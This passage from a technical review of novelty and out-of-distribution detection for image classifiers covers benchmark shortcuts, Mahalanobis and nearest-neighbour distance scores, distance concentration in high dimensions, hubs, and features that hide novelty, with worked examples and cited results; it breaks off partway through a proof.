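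### Recognising the source instead of the content

Many tests outside the one-class setting treat all of CIFAR-10 as normal and a different dataset as novel. The two datasets may differ in image size, compression or typical colours, and a detector can use any of these differences to tell them apart without recognising the objects in the images.

Ahmed and Courville demonstrated this with a deliberately crude detector that models only how often each colour value occurs in CIFAR-10 pixels. They measured its average precision, which is

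Σₖ precisionₖ × (recallₖ − recallₖ₋₁)

as the threshold moves down through the scores. For the ten road images in the first section, it is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/4 + 4/7) / 4, or about 75%. Random scores give roughly the share of novel images in the test, which is 40% there.

The colour detector had an average precision between 96.8% and 99.8% on four of five common cross-dataset tests. When Ahmed and Courville treated one CIFAR-10 class as novel and the other nine as normal, the detector averaged 11.2%, close to the 10% that random scores would give. It evidently did not get its high cross-dataset scores by recognising new objects.

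Faulty image processing can have a similar effect. Two popular test sets contain artificial noise from a bad resizing step. Xiao and colleagues list results on the original and corrected versions, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. On one of the test sets, CSI's AUROC falls from 97.5% on the original version to 90.3% on the corrected one, and their own detector's falls from 98.5% to 92.9%.

*Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) measures a related problem in detectors fitted to examples of novel data. Researchers usually test such a detector on other images from the same novel dataset. Passing this test shows that the detector hasn't memorised individual images, but it may still have learned to recognise that particular dataset.

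They therefore compared two ways of fitting. They split each novel dataset *t* into halves. In one condition, they fitted the detector on normal images and the first half of *t*. In the other, they fitted it on the same normal images and halves of all the other novel datasets. They tested both detectors on the second half of *t* and the same set of normal test images. They call the difference in AUROC, averaged over the datasets, the inflation.

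The experiments covered 11 networks trained on ImageNet and six architectures trained on CIFAR-100. For the CIFAR-100 networks, the novel datasets included handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and CIFAR-10.

| Detector | ImageNet, source seen | ImageNet, source unseen | CIFAR-100, source seen | CIFAR-100, source unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing fitted to novel images | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
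| Linear fit to 13 summary scores | 92.1 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| Linear fit to the full feature vector | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

On CIFAR-100, the detector that scored 94.5% does worse on an unseen source than a detector that never used novel images. The difference is even larger at a fixed threshold. When the threshold is set to pass 95% of normal images, the full linear fit misses 26% of novel images from a familiar source and 80% from an unfamiliar one. Small adjustments are much safer, and choosing a single constant on a designated validation dataset did not measurably inflate scores on either benchmark.

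To find the cause, Lee and Kang measured each image's distance to the average features of every class the network was trained on. They fitted one detector to these distances in a fixed class order and another to the same distances sorted by size. Sorting hides which class is closest. It reduced the inflation from 16.8 to 6.8 points on CIFAR-100, and reduced it on all 17 networks. Much of the apparent skill therefore came from learning which classes a given novel dataset lies near, and those classes differ between datasets.

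For a linear detector they also derive a formula. Let Δₜ be the shift from the average features of the normal images to those of dataset *t*, and let θₜ be the angle between that shift and the average shift of the other novel datasets. The separation lost by leaving *t* out, in standard deviations, is

‖Δₜ‖ (1 − cos θₜ)

If all novel datasets shifted in the same direction, the cosine would be 1 and there would be no loss. For features that can reveal the nearest class, the average cosine on the ImageNet networks was 0.42, an angle of about 65 degrees, so there was little sign of a common direction of "novelty" for a detector to learn. Across 274 combinations of network and feature set, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured loss.

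These results do not transfer directly to one-class CIFAR-10. Lee and Kang studied detectors attached to trained classifiers, and they did not test whether resolution or compression was responsible. One-versus-rest is also partly protected because its normal and novel test images come from the same collection. Outlier exposure is more worrying because it also fits a detector to a particular source of novelty. More varied sources should help, since the inflation shrank with each dataset that Lee and Kang added to the fit, including the last.

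Drawing all the classes from one image collection does not remove every shortcut. Ahmed and Courville noticed that ImageNet's ringneck snakes usually appear in somebody's hand and its race cars on a racetrack. A detector could separate these classes from others by recognizing the hand or the track.

### Leaving one class out

Like most of the field, Ahmed and Courville want monitors to ignore covariate shift, such as a different camera or a compression artefact. They argue that tests should focus on semantic anomalies, which are changes in content that matter for a given task.

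What counts as semantic depends on the task. A bed in a kitchen is an anomaly for a system that classifies rooms, but a system that recognises objects should recognise the bed without becoming less certain because of the kitchen.

They also advise against one-versus-rest. CIFAR-10 is a dataset for telling many classes apart, and they see little sense in training on only one of them. People who need a one-class detector are usually looking for subtle variations of the same object, whereas the benchmark's novel classes are very different objects.

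Ahmed and Courville prefer to train on nine CIFAR-10 classes, hold out the tenth as novel, and repeat this for each class. Novel images then make up 10% of the test set, instead of 90% as in the one-class benchmark. They report average precision because they consider AUROC too optimistic when novel inputs are rare.

The score was the top softmax probability of a classifier trained on the nine classes. The classifier labeled about 96% of images from those classes correctly, but the average precision for the held-out class was only 34.9%, ranging from 49.1% for deer to 14.1% for automobiles. The result for automobiles is probably poor because trucks were among the normal classes.

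An advantage of leaving one class out is that it exposes confusion between similar classes. A detector that confuses automobiles with trucks can still have a high one-versus-rest average because it easily distinguishes automobiles from frogs and birds. These easy cases cannot hide the confusion when automobiles are the only novel class.

Training the classifier to also recognise rotated images raised the average precision to 40.2%. Ahmed and Courville suggest that the extra task makes the network learn more about object shape and rely less on texture.

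They also built harder tests from similar ImageNet classes, such as ten types of car. With ambulances held out, the average precision was 11.1%, barely above the 10% expected from random scores. Detecting a new type of vehicle matters more for driving than telling a dog from a ship, since a self-driving car could plausibly meet a vehicle type missing from its training data.

Leaving one class out better represents the task of a monitor attached to a classifier, which already has several normal classes. But these numbers are not directly comparable with the one-versus-rest scores, because the measure is different and the classifier had class labels for its normal images. A monitor like Ranjbar's would have to treat all nine classes as a single "normal" class.

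### Small novelties in varied scenes

Both tests use pictures of single objects. In one-versus-rest, the normal class is one type of object and the novelties are many. For a driving monitor, the situation is nearly the opposite, because the normal class includes tunnels, motorways, rain and crowded crossings, while the novelty may be one small thing in an otherwise ordinary scene. An object of 80 by 40 pixels covers about 0.15% of a 1920 by 1080 camera image, whereas the normal event of driving out of a tunnel changes nearly every pixel.

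Some evidence suggests that skill at one kind of detection does not carry over to the other. Gui and colleagues list results for both CIFAR-10 and MVTec, a set of photographs of manufactured goods in which the anomalies are often small defects. A 2019 detector trained to recognise rotated and shifted images scores 90.1% on CIFAR-10, 25 points more than Deep SVDD, but 65.5% on MVTec, 12 points less than Deep SVDD. Factory photographs differ from road scenes in many ways, and rotation is a poor clue for products that look the same from every side. Still, anyone who chose between these two detectors by CIFAR-10 score would have picked the worse one for finding defects.

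A road scene can be novel because it combines familiar objects in an unusual way. Any driving network has been trained on traffic lights and trucks, but a traffic light strapped to the back of a truck could make the car brake for no reason. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a monitor for such cases. It gives a large language model a description of the objects in the scene and prompts it to reason step by step about which of them might cause the driving system to make a mistake. In tests on a driving system and a robot arm, the monitor's assessments generally agreed with human reasoning. CIFAR-10 does not test for this problem, because every novel image in it shows a different kind of object from the training images.

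## Why do distance scores weaken in high-dimensional feature spaces?

Many of the detectors described so far measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. An unfamiliar image should lie far away, but a feature vector typically has hundreds of numbers. If only a few of them differ from their usual values, random variation in the rest can hide the difference.

Results with these detectors vary widely. Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, trained a network on 500 ImageNet classes and tested it on scene photographs from Places. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 59.2%, while the network's top softmax probability, a much cruder score, had 82.3%. When they trained on half of the Places classes and treated the other half as novel, Mahalanobis distance scored higher, at 71.4% compared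 with 58.9% for softmax.

### The Mahalanobis score

Suppose the features have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another. A move of 5 units along the wide direction is half a standard deviation and adds 0.25 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. The same move along the narrow direction adds 25.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, describe the usual procedure for a classifier with *K* classes:

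1. Pass all *N* training images through the network and record each feature vector *z*ᵢ, usually from the layer just before the classification layer.
2. Compute the mean feature vector μₖ of each class.
3. Subtract from every *z*ᵢ the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix *C* from all the differences: *C* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*z*ᵢ − μ₍ᵢ₎)(*z*ᵢ − μ₍ᵢ₎)ᵀ, where μ₍ᵢ₎ is the mean of image *i*'s class.
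4. For a new image with features *z*, compute *M*ₖ(*z*) = (*z* − μₖ)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*z* − μₖ) for each class.
5. Take the smallest *M*ₖ(*z*) as the novelty score.

The procedure models each class as a Gaussian, with the same covariance for every class. A one-class detector has no class labels, so it uses a single mean, as the Gaussian predecessor of the Ranjbar monitor does.

### The nearest-neighbour score

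The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score makes no assumption about the shape of the cloud. Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, use it in this form:

1. Pass the training images through the network, scale each feature vector to length 1 and store it.
2. Scale the new image's feature vector to length 1 as well.
3. Compute its distance to every stored vector.
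4. Sort the distances and take the *k*-th smallest, *r*ₖ, as the novelty score.

For CIFAR-100, *k* was set to 20. A *k* above 1 protects against a single odd training image that lies near a novel one.

The score is also a rough density estimate. If *V* is the volume of a ball of radius *r*ₖ around the new image, the estimated density of normal data there is (*k* − 1)/(*NV*). A large *r*ₖ means a low density, which is the first section's statistical definition of an anomaly. Because kNN uses only nearby points, it handles a class with separate groups better than a single mean does.

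But "locally" is hard to apply in a space with many dimensions. Ghosal and colleagues take 50,000 points spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1 and ask how large a smaller cube must be to contain ten of them. In two dimensions, sides of length 0.014 would be enough, but in 2,048 dimensions they must be 0.9958 long, nearly as long as those of the full cube.

### Distance concentration

In 1999, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved a general version of this. Take a fixed number of data points and a query point in *m* dimensions, and let *d* be the distance from the query to a random data point. Suppose that, for some constant *p* > 0,

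Var(*d*ᵖ / E[*d*ᵖ]) → 0 as *m* grows

Then for any ε > 0, the probability that the farthest point is at most (1 + ε) times as far away as the nearest one tends to 1. This follows because, under this condition, every distance divided by a common scale converges to the same constant, including the smallest and largest, so their ratio converges to 1.

How quickly distances become similar depends on the data. For two points whose coordinates are all independent and follow a standard normal distribution, the squared difference in one coordinate has mean 2 and variance 8. Over *m* coordinates, the squared distance has mean 2*m* and standard deviation √(8*m*), so the ratio of standard deviation to mean is √(2/*m*). This ratio is 100% in two dimensions, 12.5% in 128 and 6.25% in 512. In simulations by Beyer and colleagues, the nearest and farthest points could become hard to tell apart by distance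 with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions.

The condition does not always hold. If all the points lie on a straight line, adding coordinates changes nothing, because the problem still has one dimension. Tight clusters are another exception if the query falls inside one. The query's own cluster then stays clearly closer than the rest, although the points within it become hard to tell apart. This is encouraging for a classifier whose features form clusters, but a novel image may not fall inside any of them.

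Ordinary correlation between coordinates is not enough to escape. Beyer and colleagues give an example in which every coordinate correlates with every other and distances still concentrate. They do so even when the variance of the *i*-th coordinate shrinks as 1/*i*, but much more slowly. For bell-shaped data with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the relative spread of the squared distance is √(2/*D*′), where

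*D*′ = (Σ λ)² / Σ λ²

is an effective number of dimensions. With 512 coordinates and variances of 1/*i*, *D*′ is only about 28. Network features often have a few strong directions and many weak ones, so plain distances between them should concentrate less than the length of the vector suggests. The Mahalanobis distance gives up this advantage. It divides each direction by its variance, so all 512 directions count equally.

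Detection can still work when distances concentrate. If novel images are on average 5% farther away than normal ones, and distances within each group vary by only 1%, a threshold separates the groups easily. Whether detection works depends on whether the extra dimensions help to separate the groups or only add noise.

### Hubs

High dimensions cause another problem for kNN. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) counts how often each point appears among the *k* nearest neighbours of other points. Each point has *k* neighbours, so the average count is always *k*. But under commonly used assumptions about the data, the counts become very uneven as the dimension grows. A few points, called hubs, are neighbours of very many others, so the rest must appear less often.

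According to Criteo AI Lab's *On Nearest Neighbors and Hubs in High-Dimensional Data*, high-dimensional data produces hubs only if it has some centrality, meaning that some points lie closer to the middle than others. In a standard bell-shaped cloud in *m* dimensions, a point at distance *r* from the centre has an average squared distance of *r*² + *m* to the other points, so points near the centre are closer to the others on average. This hardly matters in two dimensions, where most points have a very close neighbour. In hundreds of dimensions almost no points do, so the small advantage of the central points can determine which points are nearest neighbours.

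Data on a line cannot have large hubs. A point is among another's *k* nearest neighbours only if fewer than *k* points lie between them. At most *k* points on each side meet this condition, so no point can be a neighbour of more than 2*k* others. Data with low intrinsic dimension should therefore suffer less from hubs, as they do from concentration.

A hub may also be close to a novel image, making the image's distance score misleadingly low. It is less clear how much this harms novelty monitors in practice, since researchers first noticed hubs in other applications, such as recommender systems.

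### One useful direction among many

The Mahalanobis score has a form that makes the effect of extra dimensions easy to calculate. Any covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the training features are uncorrelated. Let λ_*d* be the variance along direction *d* (the eigenvalue), and let *l*_*d* be how far the new image lies from the mean in that direction. Then

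*M*(*z*) = Σ_*d* *l*_*d*² / λ_*d*

Each term is a squared number of standard deviations, and the score simply adds them up.

Suppose the normal features are Gaussian, and a novel image differs from them in only one respect: along one direction its average position is four standard deviations from the mean. Using that direction alone, the novel image has position 4 + *Z* and the normal image *Z*′, where *Z* and *Z*′ are independent standard normal variables. The novel image scores higher when (4 + *Z*)² > *Z*′², or equivalently when

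(4 + *Z* − *Z*′)(4 + *Z* + *Z*′) > 0

The two factors are independent, and each is positive with probability Φ(4/√2) = 0.9977, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The product is positive when both are positive or both negative, so the AUROC is 0.9977² + 0.0023², or 99.5%.

Now add directions in which novel and normal images do not differ, for a total of *D*. For a normal image, each term has mean 1 and variance 2, so the score has mean *D* and variance 2*D*. For the novel image, the displaced term is 16 + 8*Z* + *Z*², with mean 17 and variance 66. Its total score has mean *D* + 16 and variance 2*D* + 64. The difference between the two scores therefore has mean 16 and variance 4*D* + 64, and for large *D* it is roughly normal, so

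AUROC ≈ Φ(16 / √(4*D* + 64))

| Directions in the score | Average difference | Standard deviation of the difference | AUROC | Novel images caught when 95% of normal images pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 99.5% | 98% |
| 128 | 16 | 24 | 75% | 28% |
| 512 | 16 | 46 | 64% | 13% |

As feature directions are added, the average difference in distance score between novel and familiar images stays at 16, but each new direction adds random variation to the score. With 512 directions, the monitor misses seven of every eight novel images.

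### Variation that all classes share

Ren and colleagues found a similar effect in a real network trained on CIFAR-100. The novel data came from CIFAR-10, which has similar photographs but different classes. In the 120 directions with the largest variance, the novel images lay clearly farther out than the normal ones. In the remaining directions, the two groups had about the same distances, and these made up a large part of the total distance. The AUROC of the total distance was 75.0%.

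Their repair, the relative Mahalanobis distance, fits one more Gaussian to all the training features without regard to class. If *M*₀ is the distance under this background model, the new score is the smallest value of

*M*ₖ(*z*) − *M*₀(*z*)

In a direction where all classes have the same mean, the class model and the background model are nearly identical, so subtracting the background term from the class term removes the noise. Where class means differ, the background variance is larger than the variance within a class, so most of the class term remains. In a simulation with one useful direction, the subtraction raised AUROC from 83.1% to 100%.

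On real data the gains are smaller and depend on the network. The table gives AUROC in percent. The genomics benchmark contains DNA sequences, and CLINC contains written user requests.

| Normal data and network | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Top softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, trained from scratch | 74.9 | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | 88.5 | 89.7 | 89.3 |
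| Genomics, trained from scratch | 53.1 | 69.0 | 66.5 |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer, pretrained only | 67.2 | 79.9 | – |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer, fine-tuned | 94.4 | 93.1 | 92.3 |
| CLINC, language model, pretrained only | 75.5 | 92.0 | – |
| CLINC, language model, fine-tuned | 97.9 | 97.6 | 97.0 |

For the networks trained from scratch on CIFAR, the subtraction mostly brings the Mahalanobis score up to the level of the old softmax method. After fine-tuning (further training of a pretrained network on the normal classes), the advantage disappears except on genomics. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning makes most features informative, leaving little shared variation to subtract. Fine-tuning the vision transformer added 27 points to the plain Mahalanobis score, about twice as much as the subtraction had added before fine-tuning.

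The genomics results also show that choosing when to stop training by accuracy alone can make the plain score worse at detection. Between training steps 50,000 and 500,000, classification accuracy on test data rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, but the plain score's AUROC fell from 66.2% to 53.1%. The relative score's AUROC rose along with accuracy and then levelled off.

A one-class monitor cannot use this repair as it stands. With only one class, the class model and the background model are the same Gaussian, so the difference is zero for every image. The engineer would need another source for the background model.

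### Feature lengths that differ between classes

The Mahalanobis score also assumes that one covariance matrix fits every class. Suppose that, along one direction, class A's features have a standard deviation of 1 and class B's have a standard deviation of 3. If the classes are equally large, the shared variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. A novel image 4 units from A's mean, far outside A's normal range, contributes 16/5 = 3.2 to its distance from A. An ordinary member of B, 6 units from B's mean, contributes 36/5 = 7.2 to its distance from B, so the monitor would flag this normal image before the novel one.

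*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traces much of this mismatch to the length of the feature vectors. If the features of a class were Gaussian in a thousand or so dimensions, concentration would make their lengths nearly equal. In several networks, however, the lengths vary widely both within and between classes, and images with short vectors get low novelty scores whether they are normal or not. Detection improved when Müller and Hein artificially lengthened the vectors of novel images and got worse when they shortened them.

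This explains some of the failures that occur even on very simple images. Black or single-colour images produce weak responses in a network and therefore short feature vectors. In 17 tests with simple artificial images, the Mahalanobis score failed 10 with the SwinV2 network and 14 with another network.

Dividing every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance matrix and the score fixes the problem. With this change, both networks passed all 17 tests. Müller and Hein then compared 44 ImageNet networks on five novel datasets, setting the threshold to pass 95% of normal images. The average share of novel images the monitor missed fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. On NINCO, a collection of unfamiliar classes cleaned of ImageNet objects, the share missed with SwinV2 fell from 58.2% to 31.3%.

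The repair also spread false alarms slightly more evenly across classes. SwinV2's monitor wrongly rejected normal images from 634 of the 1,000 classes before the repair and from 728 afterwards. Without the repair, a class with unusually long vectors could set off far more than its share of alarms in a deployed monitor.

Three of the 44 networks got worse. Two of them belong to a family whose feature lengths were already well behaved, so dividing by length probably removed useful information without correcting anything. The repair also adds nothing to the kNN score above or to the Ranjbar monitor, because both already scale their vectors to length 1.

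### Irrelevant features in nearest-neighbour search

Ghosal and colleagues address irrelevant features by changing how the network learns. In their example, a tail and a nose help to recognise a dog but may be irrelevant for a bird. An ordinary classifier computes the raw number for a class by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding all the products. Their method, subspace nearest neighbour, adds only the *s* largest products, so the network must learn to recognise each image from a limited set of features. After training, the monitor computes the usual kNN distance on the new feature vectors.

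With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and a threshold that passes 95% of normal images, the average share of novel images missed across the novel datasets fell from 47.2% to 31.3%. The best setting kept a quarter of the 342 features for each class. Keeping only 5% worked less well, presumably because it also discarded useful features.

Ghosal and colleagues explain the gain with a bound on how well kNN estimates density in *m* dimensions. The error term grows in proportion to

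(*k*/*N*)^(1/*m*) + *k*^(−1/2)

With *k* = 20 and *N* = 50,000, the first part of the bound is 0.977 for 342 dimensions and 0.913 for 86. Cutting the dimensions to a quarter therefore barely changes the bound, so the cut alone seems unlikely to explain such a large improvement. The paper's comparisons suggest that the choice of features matters more than the number. The monitor missed 42.2% of novel images when the network trained with a random quarter of the features, and 64.0% when it trained with the least relevant quarter.

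The gain is smaller for near OOD inputs. With CIFAR-10 as normal and CIFAR-100 as novel, the share missed fell from 58.3% to 50.1%. A simple score computed from an ordinary classifier's raw outputs missed about the same share, 50.6%. The method also requires class labels and retraining, so engineers cannot just add it to a finished driving network.

### Too few images for the covariance matrix

A covariance matrix for 512 features has 131,328 distinct entries to estimate. If there are fewer training images than features, the estimated matrix has some zero eigenvalues and cannot be inverted. With somewhat more images, the inverse exists but is unreliable. The estimate understates the variance in some directions, so the score exaggerates ordinary variation along them.

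The worked example gives an idea of the cost. Let γ = *D*/*n*, where *n* is the number of training images. For Gaussian data in many dimensions, random matrix theory shows that estimating the covariance multiplies the average difference between novel and normal scores by 1/(1 − γ), but multiplies the standard deviation by 1/(1 − γ)^(3/2). The result is

AUROC ≈ Φ(16 √(1 − γ) / √(4*D* + 64))

With 128 features and the 5,000 training images of a CIFAR-10 class, this figure is less than half a point below the 75% in the table. It falls to 68% with 256 images and 62% with 160. Estimation error is therefore unlikely to explain poor results on CIFAR-10 with 128 features. It could matter for a driving monitor with long feature vectors and footage from only a few trips, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical and many thousands of them may be equivalent to far fewer independent images.

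A standard remedy is shrinkage, which replaces *C* with (1 − α)*C* + α*cI*, where *c* is the average eigenvalue, *I* is the identity matrix and α lies between 0 and 1. This raises the smallest eigenvalues, so the score no longer divides by numbers close to zero. At α = 1 all directions have equal weight and the score becomes ordinary squared distance, up to a constant factor. Engineers can also drop the directions with the lowest variance. Both remedies reduce the influence of low-variance directions, which is a mistake if novel inputs differ from normal ones in those directions.

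### When the low-variance directions help

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found that distance scores sometimes weaken in high-dimensional feature spaces. They trained a network with 512 features on CIFAR-10 and used SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, as the novel data. They then calculated the Mahalanobis score from only some of the directions in feature space, which they ranked from highest variance to lowest.

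| Directions used | AUROC against SVHN (%) |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 93.9 |
| 1 to 9 | 88.1 |
| 10 to 512 | 94.1 |

The nine widest directions add almost nothing to out-of-distribution detection beyond what the other 503 provide, but they matter most for classification. In a separate test, a simple classifier labelled 94.1% of images correctly using only those nine, the same as with all 512, but only 20.5% using the other 503. Kamoi and Kobayashi conclude that the Mahalanobis score works mainly through information that the classifier hardly uses. The score also depends little on class labels, since a version with a single mean for all ten classes still scored 93.9%.

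This result is compatible with Ren and colleagues' apparently opposite finding because the two concern different kinds of novelty. House numbers look very different from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, and Kamoi and Kobayashi observed that house-number features spread more widely than normal ones even along the narrow directions. Small differences in spread add up over many directions. Suppose novel features have a standard deviation 10% larger than normal in each of 503 independent directions. A single direction gives an AUROC of only 53%, but the sum over all of them gives 98%. High dimension helps here because every added direction contributes some signal as well as noise.

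The CIFAR-10 classes that Ren and colleagues used as novelties are much more like their normal data. They apparently differ from it mainly in the directions that also separate the normal classes from each other, and the remaining directions add noise, as in the worked example. The two experiments also differ in other ways, including the network and the number of normal classes, so the kind of novelty may not be the whole explanation.

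If distance scores weaken mainly because of variation that all classes share, the relative Mahalanobis distance should have a drawback. A novel image displaced by four standard deviations along a shared direction adds 16 to *M*ₖ, the squared distance to class *k*, and about 16 to *M*₀, the squared distance to the training data as a whole. Subtracting *M*₀ from *M*ₖ then removes the evidence that the image is novel. Results from Müller and Hein fit this for one network, ConvNeXtV2-B. The relative score missed fewer NINCO images than the plain score (28.1% against 30.3%) but more texture images (33.2% against 30.4%). For SwinV2, the relative score did better on both, so the drawback evidently doesn't apply to every network.

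It is also unclear what the narrow directions respond to. SVHN differs from CIFAR-10 in both source and content, and a detector could be detecting either difference. Kamoi and Kobayashi also tested the full version of the method, which combines Mahalanobis scores from several layers using weights fitted to examples of novel images. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and one of their networks, it scored 98.2% on LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, when the weights were fitted to other LSUN images, but 43.4%, worse than chance, when they were fitted to SVHN.

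## When do the features themselves hide the novelty?

The repairs in the previous section all change how a monitor measures the distance between feature vectors, so they don't help if the network gives novel images the same features as normal ones. A novelty score is a function of the feature vector *z*. If *z* has the same distribution for normal and novel images, the score does too, and the AUROC is 50% whatever formula the monitor uses. Switching to the network's outputs doesn't help either, because the network computes them from *z*.

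Ordinary training can easily produce features that hide novelty. A classifier only has to tell its own classes apart, so training on cars and trucks does not reward features that distinguish either from a dog.

### Dogs among the cats

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It labelled 95% of images from these classes correctly. But with dogs as the novel class, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. When they plotted the two directions in which the features varied most, the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats. Presumably the network had learned to recognise cats by things like fur and a face, which are enough to rule out airplanes and trucks.

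Confidence scores can fail in the same way. A smaller network trained on automobiles and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

These networks had only two or three classes to separate, so they needed very few features. A network trained on ImageNet's thousand classes has to learn many more, which may or may not include the ones a monitor needs.

### Indistinguishable features and irrelevant features

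Li and colleagues tested this on four ImageNet networks, two ResNets and two vision transformers. The novel images came from Textures, from iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals) and from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of classes that do not overlap with the usual thousand. For each combination they compared three AUROC scores:

1. *A*_M is the score of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, using all the features.
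2. *A*_P is the score of the same distance after principal component analysis, which finds the directions of largest variance. Li and colleagues ran the analysis on normal and novel features together and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number worked best.
3. *A*_O is the score of a linear classifier that they trained on both normal and novel features and tested on held-out images. They call it the oracle, because it learns from novel examples that a real monitor would not have.

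The error of the ordinary monitor then splits into three parts:

1 − *A*_M = (*A*_P − *A*_M) + (*A*_O − *A*_P) + (1 − *A*_O)

Suppose the three scores are 75%, 87% and 92%. Of the 25 points of error, 12 come from irrelevant features, which add noise to the distance. Another 8 come from indistinguishable features, where even the oracle cannot separate the two groups. The remaining 5 have some other cause, such as the shape of the distance formula.

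Both causes mattered. The oracle could not cleanly separate normal from novel images on the harder datasets. Choosing the best directions raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average, and for the vision transformers it closed nearly all the gap to the oracle.

The best choice of feature directions depends on the novel images, so an engineer cannot make it in advance. For the smaller vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist significantly worse. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which estimates the irrelevant variation from normal data alone, helped little or not at all on the vision transformers and sometimes lowered the score.

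The two causes call for different remedies. If features are irrelevant, *z* still contains evidence of novelty, but the monitor has no information about which features carry it, so a few well-chosen novel examples could help. Fixing indistinguishable features requires changing the network.

Li and colleagues call the oracle's error irreducible and argue that no method based on these features can do better. This seems too strong, because their oracle is linear. In the previous section's example, novel features differed from normal ones only in their spread. A sum of squares reached 98% there, but any linear classifier would score 50%. The oracle is still a useful estimate of how much information is easy to extract.

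### A better model of normal data can be a worse detector

Li and colleagues also shrank the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis distance in steps, from the estimate on ResNet-50 features to the identity matrix. With each step, the model fitted the normal data less well, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose.

They explain the general problem with a one-dimensional example. Normal data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and novel data follow the same curve shifted to mean 2. A monitor built from the exact distribution of the normal data scores each point by its distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5% by the same calculation as in the previous section. A monitor that scores points by how far to the right they lie reaches 92.1%, because it uses the fact that novel data lie to the right, which no amount of normal data could reveal.

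This limits how much a monitor can gain by modelling its training footage more accurately. How much the monitor loses in practice depends on the novelty. If novel points could lie on either side of 0, distance from 0 would be the sensible score.

### Other remedies

Researchers have proposed several changes to the classifier itself, and Li and colleagues tested the main ones.

Outlier exposure trains a network to be uncertain about images from a separate outlier collection. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this improved detection on most sets of new classes, though not on MNIST's handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. But the network's accuracy on altered images of its own ten classes, such as blurred or noisy ones, fell by over 10%. This would be a bad tradeoff for a self-driving car if it detected unfamiliar objects better but recognised pedestrians in fog less reliably.

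A network was trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an explicit "other" class. It correctly put bottles and cans into "other", but failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Some monitors estimate uncertainty about a network's weights by comparing the answers of several networks, or of several plausible settings of one network's weights, and treat disagreement as a sign of novelty. As normal data grows, the plausible settings become more alike and the disagreement shrinks, even though the world contains just as many unfamiliar objects. Li and colleagues found that detection got worse as they added training data in a test with three classes.

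**Combining scores.** Adding the Mahalanobis and softmax scores together helped some networks on Textures but gave no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist.

The experiments by Li and colleagues support the claim that these monitors make errors that better scoring will not remove, and that nobody can tell from normal data alone which novelties will cause them. They conclude more broadly that using classifiers in this way is "a wholly misspecified enterprise, with no easy fix". But a monitor with these errors could still be useful if nobody relies on it to catch every novelty.

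### Training on one kind of image

Features should be poorest when all the training images come from a single setting, such as one type of microscope. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, give an idealised argument for this. They divide an image *x* into class features *x*_y, which determine the label, and domain features *x*_d, which mark it as, say, an X-ray and are independent of the class features. They then assume that training minimises

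*I*(*x*; *z*) − β *I*(*z*; *y*)

where *y* is the label and *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term penalises everything that *z* retains about the image, and the second rewards what *z* retains about the label. Domain features incur the penalty without earning any reward, so at the optimum *I*(*x*_d; *z*) = 0. In their example, a network might classify Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur because it ignores his colour.

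Real networks do not compress this thoroughly, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The result also concerns the training distribution, so a network that ignores small differences in tone between X-rays might still react strongly to a colour photograph.

A newer paper with the same lead author, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, makes a related argument about distances. The means of *C* classes span at most *C* − 1 directions. If training squeezes each class almost to a point, nearly all the variation lies in those few directions, the class subspace. The effective rank measures how far this has gone:

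*r* = exp(−Σᵢ *q*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ)

where *q*ᵢ is the share of the total variance along direction *i*. If the variance is spread equally over ten directions, *r* is 10. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but after training on six types of colon tissue its effective rank was 5.2.

The theorem concerns the kNN distance and rests on three assumptions:

- Outside the class subspace, normal features have an average squared length of at most τ².
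- Novel features are similarly short there. The theorem does not list this condition, but the proof uses it.
- Inside the class subspace, novel features differ from normal ones by at most ε on average.

The conclusion is that

*W*₁ ≤ ε + 4τ²

where *W*₁, the Wasserstein distance, is the average amount by which someone would have to shift the normal scores to turn their distribution into that of the novel scores. The proof has three steps:

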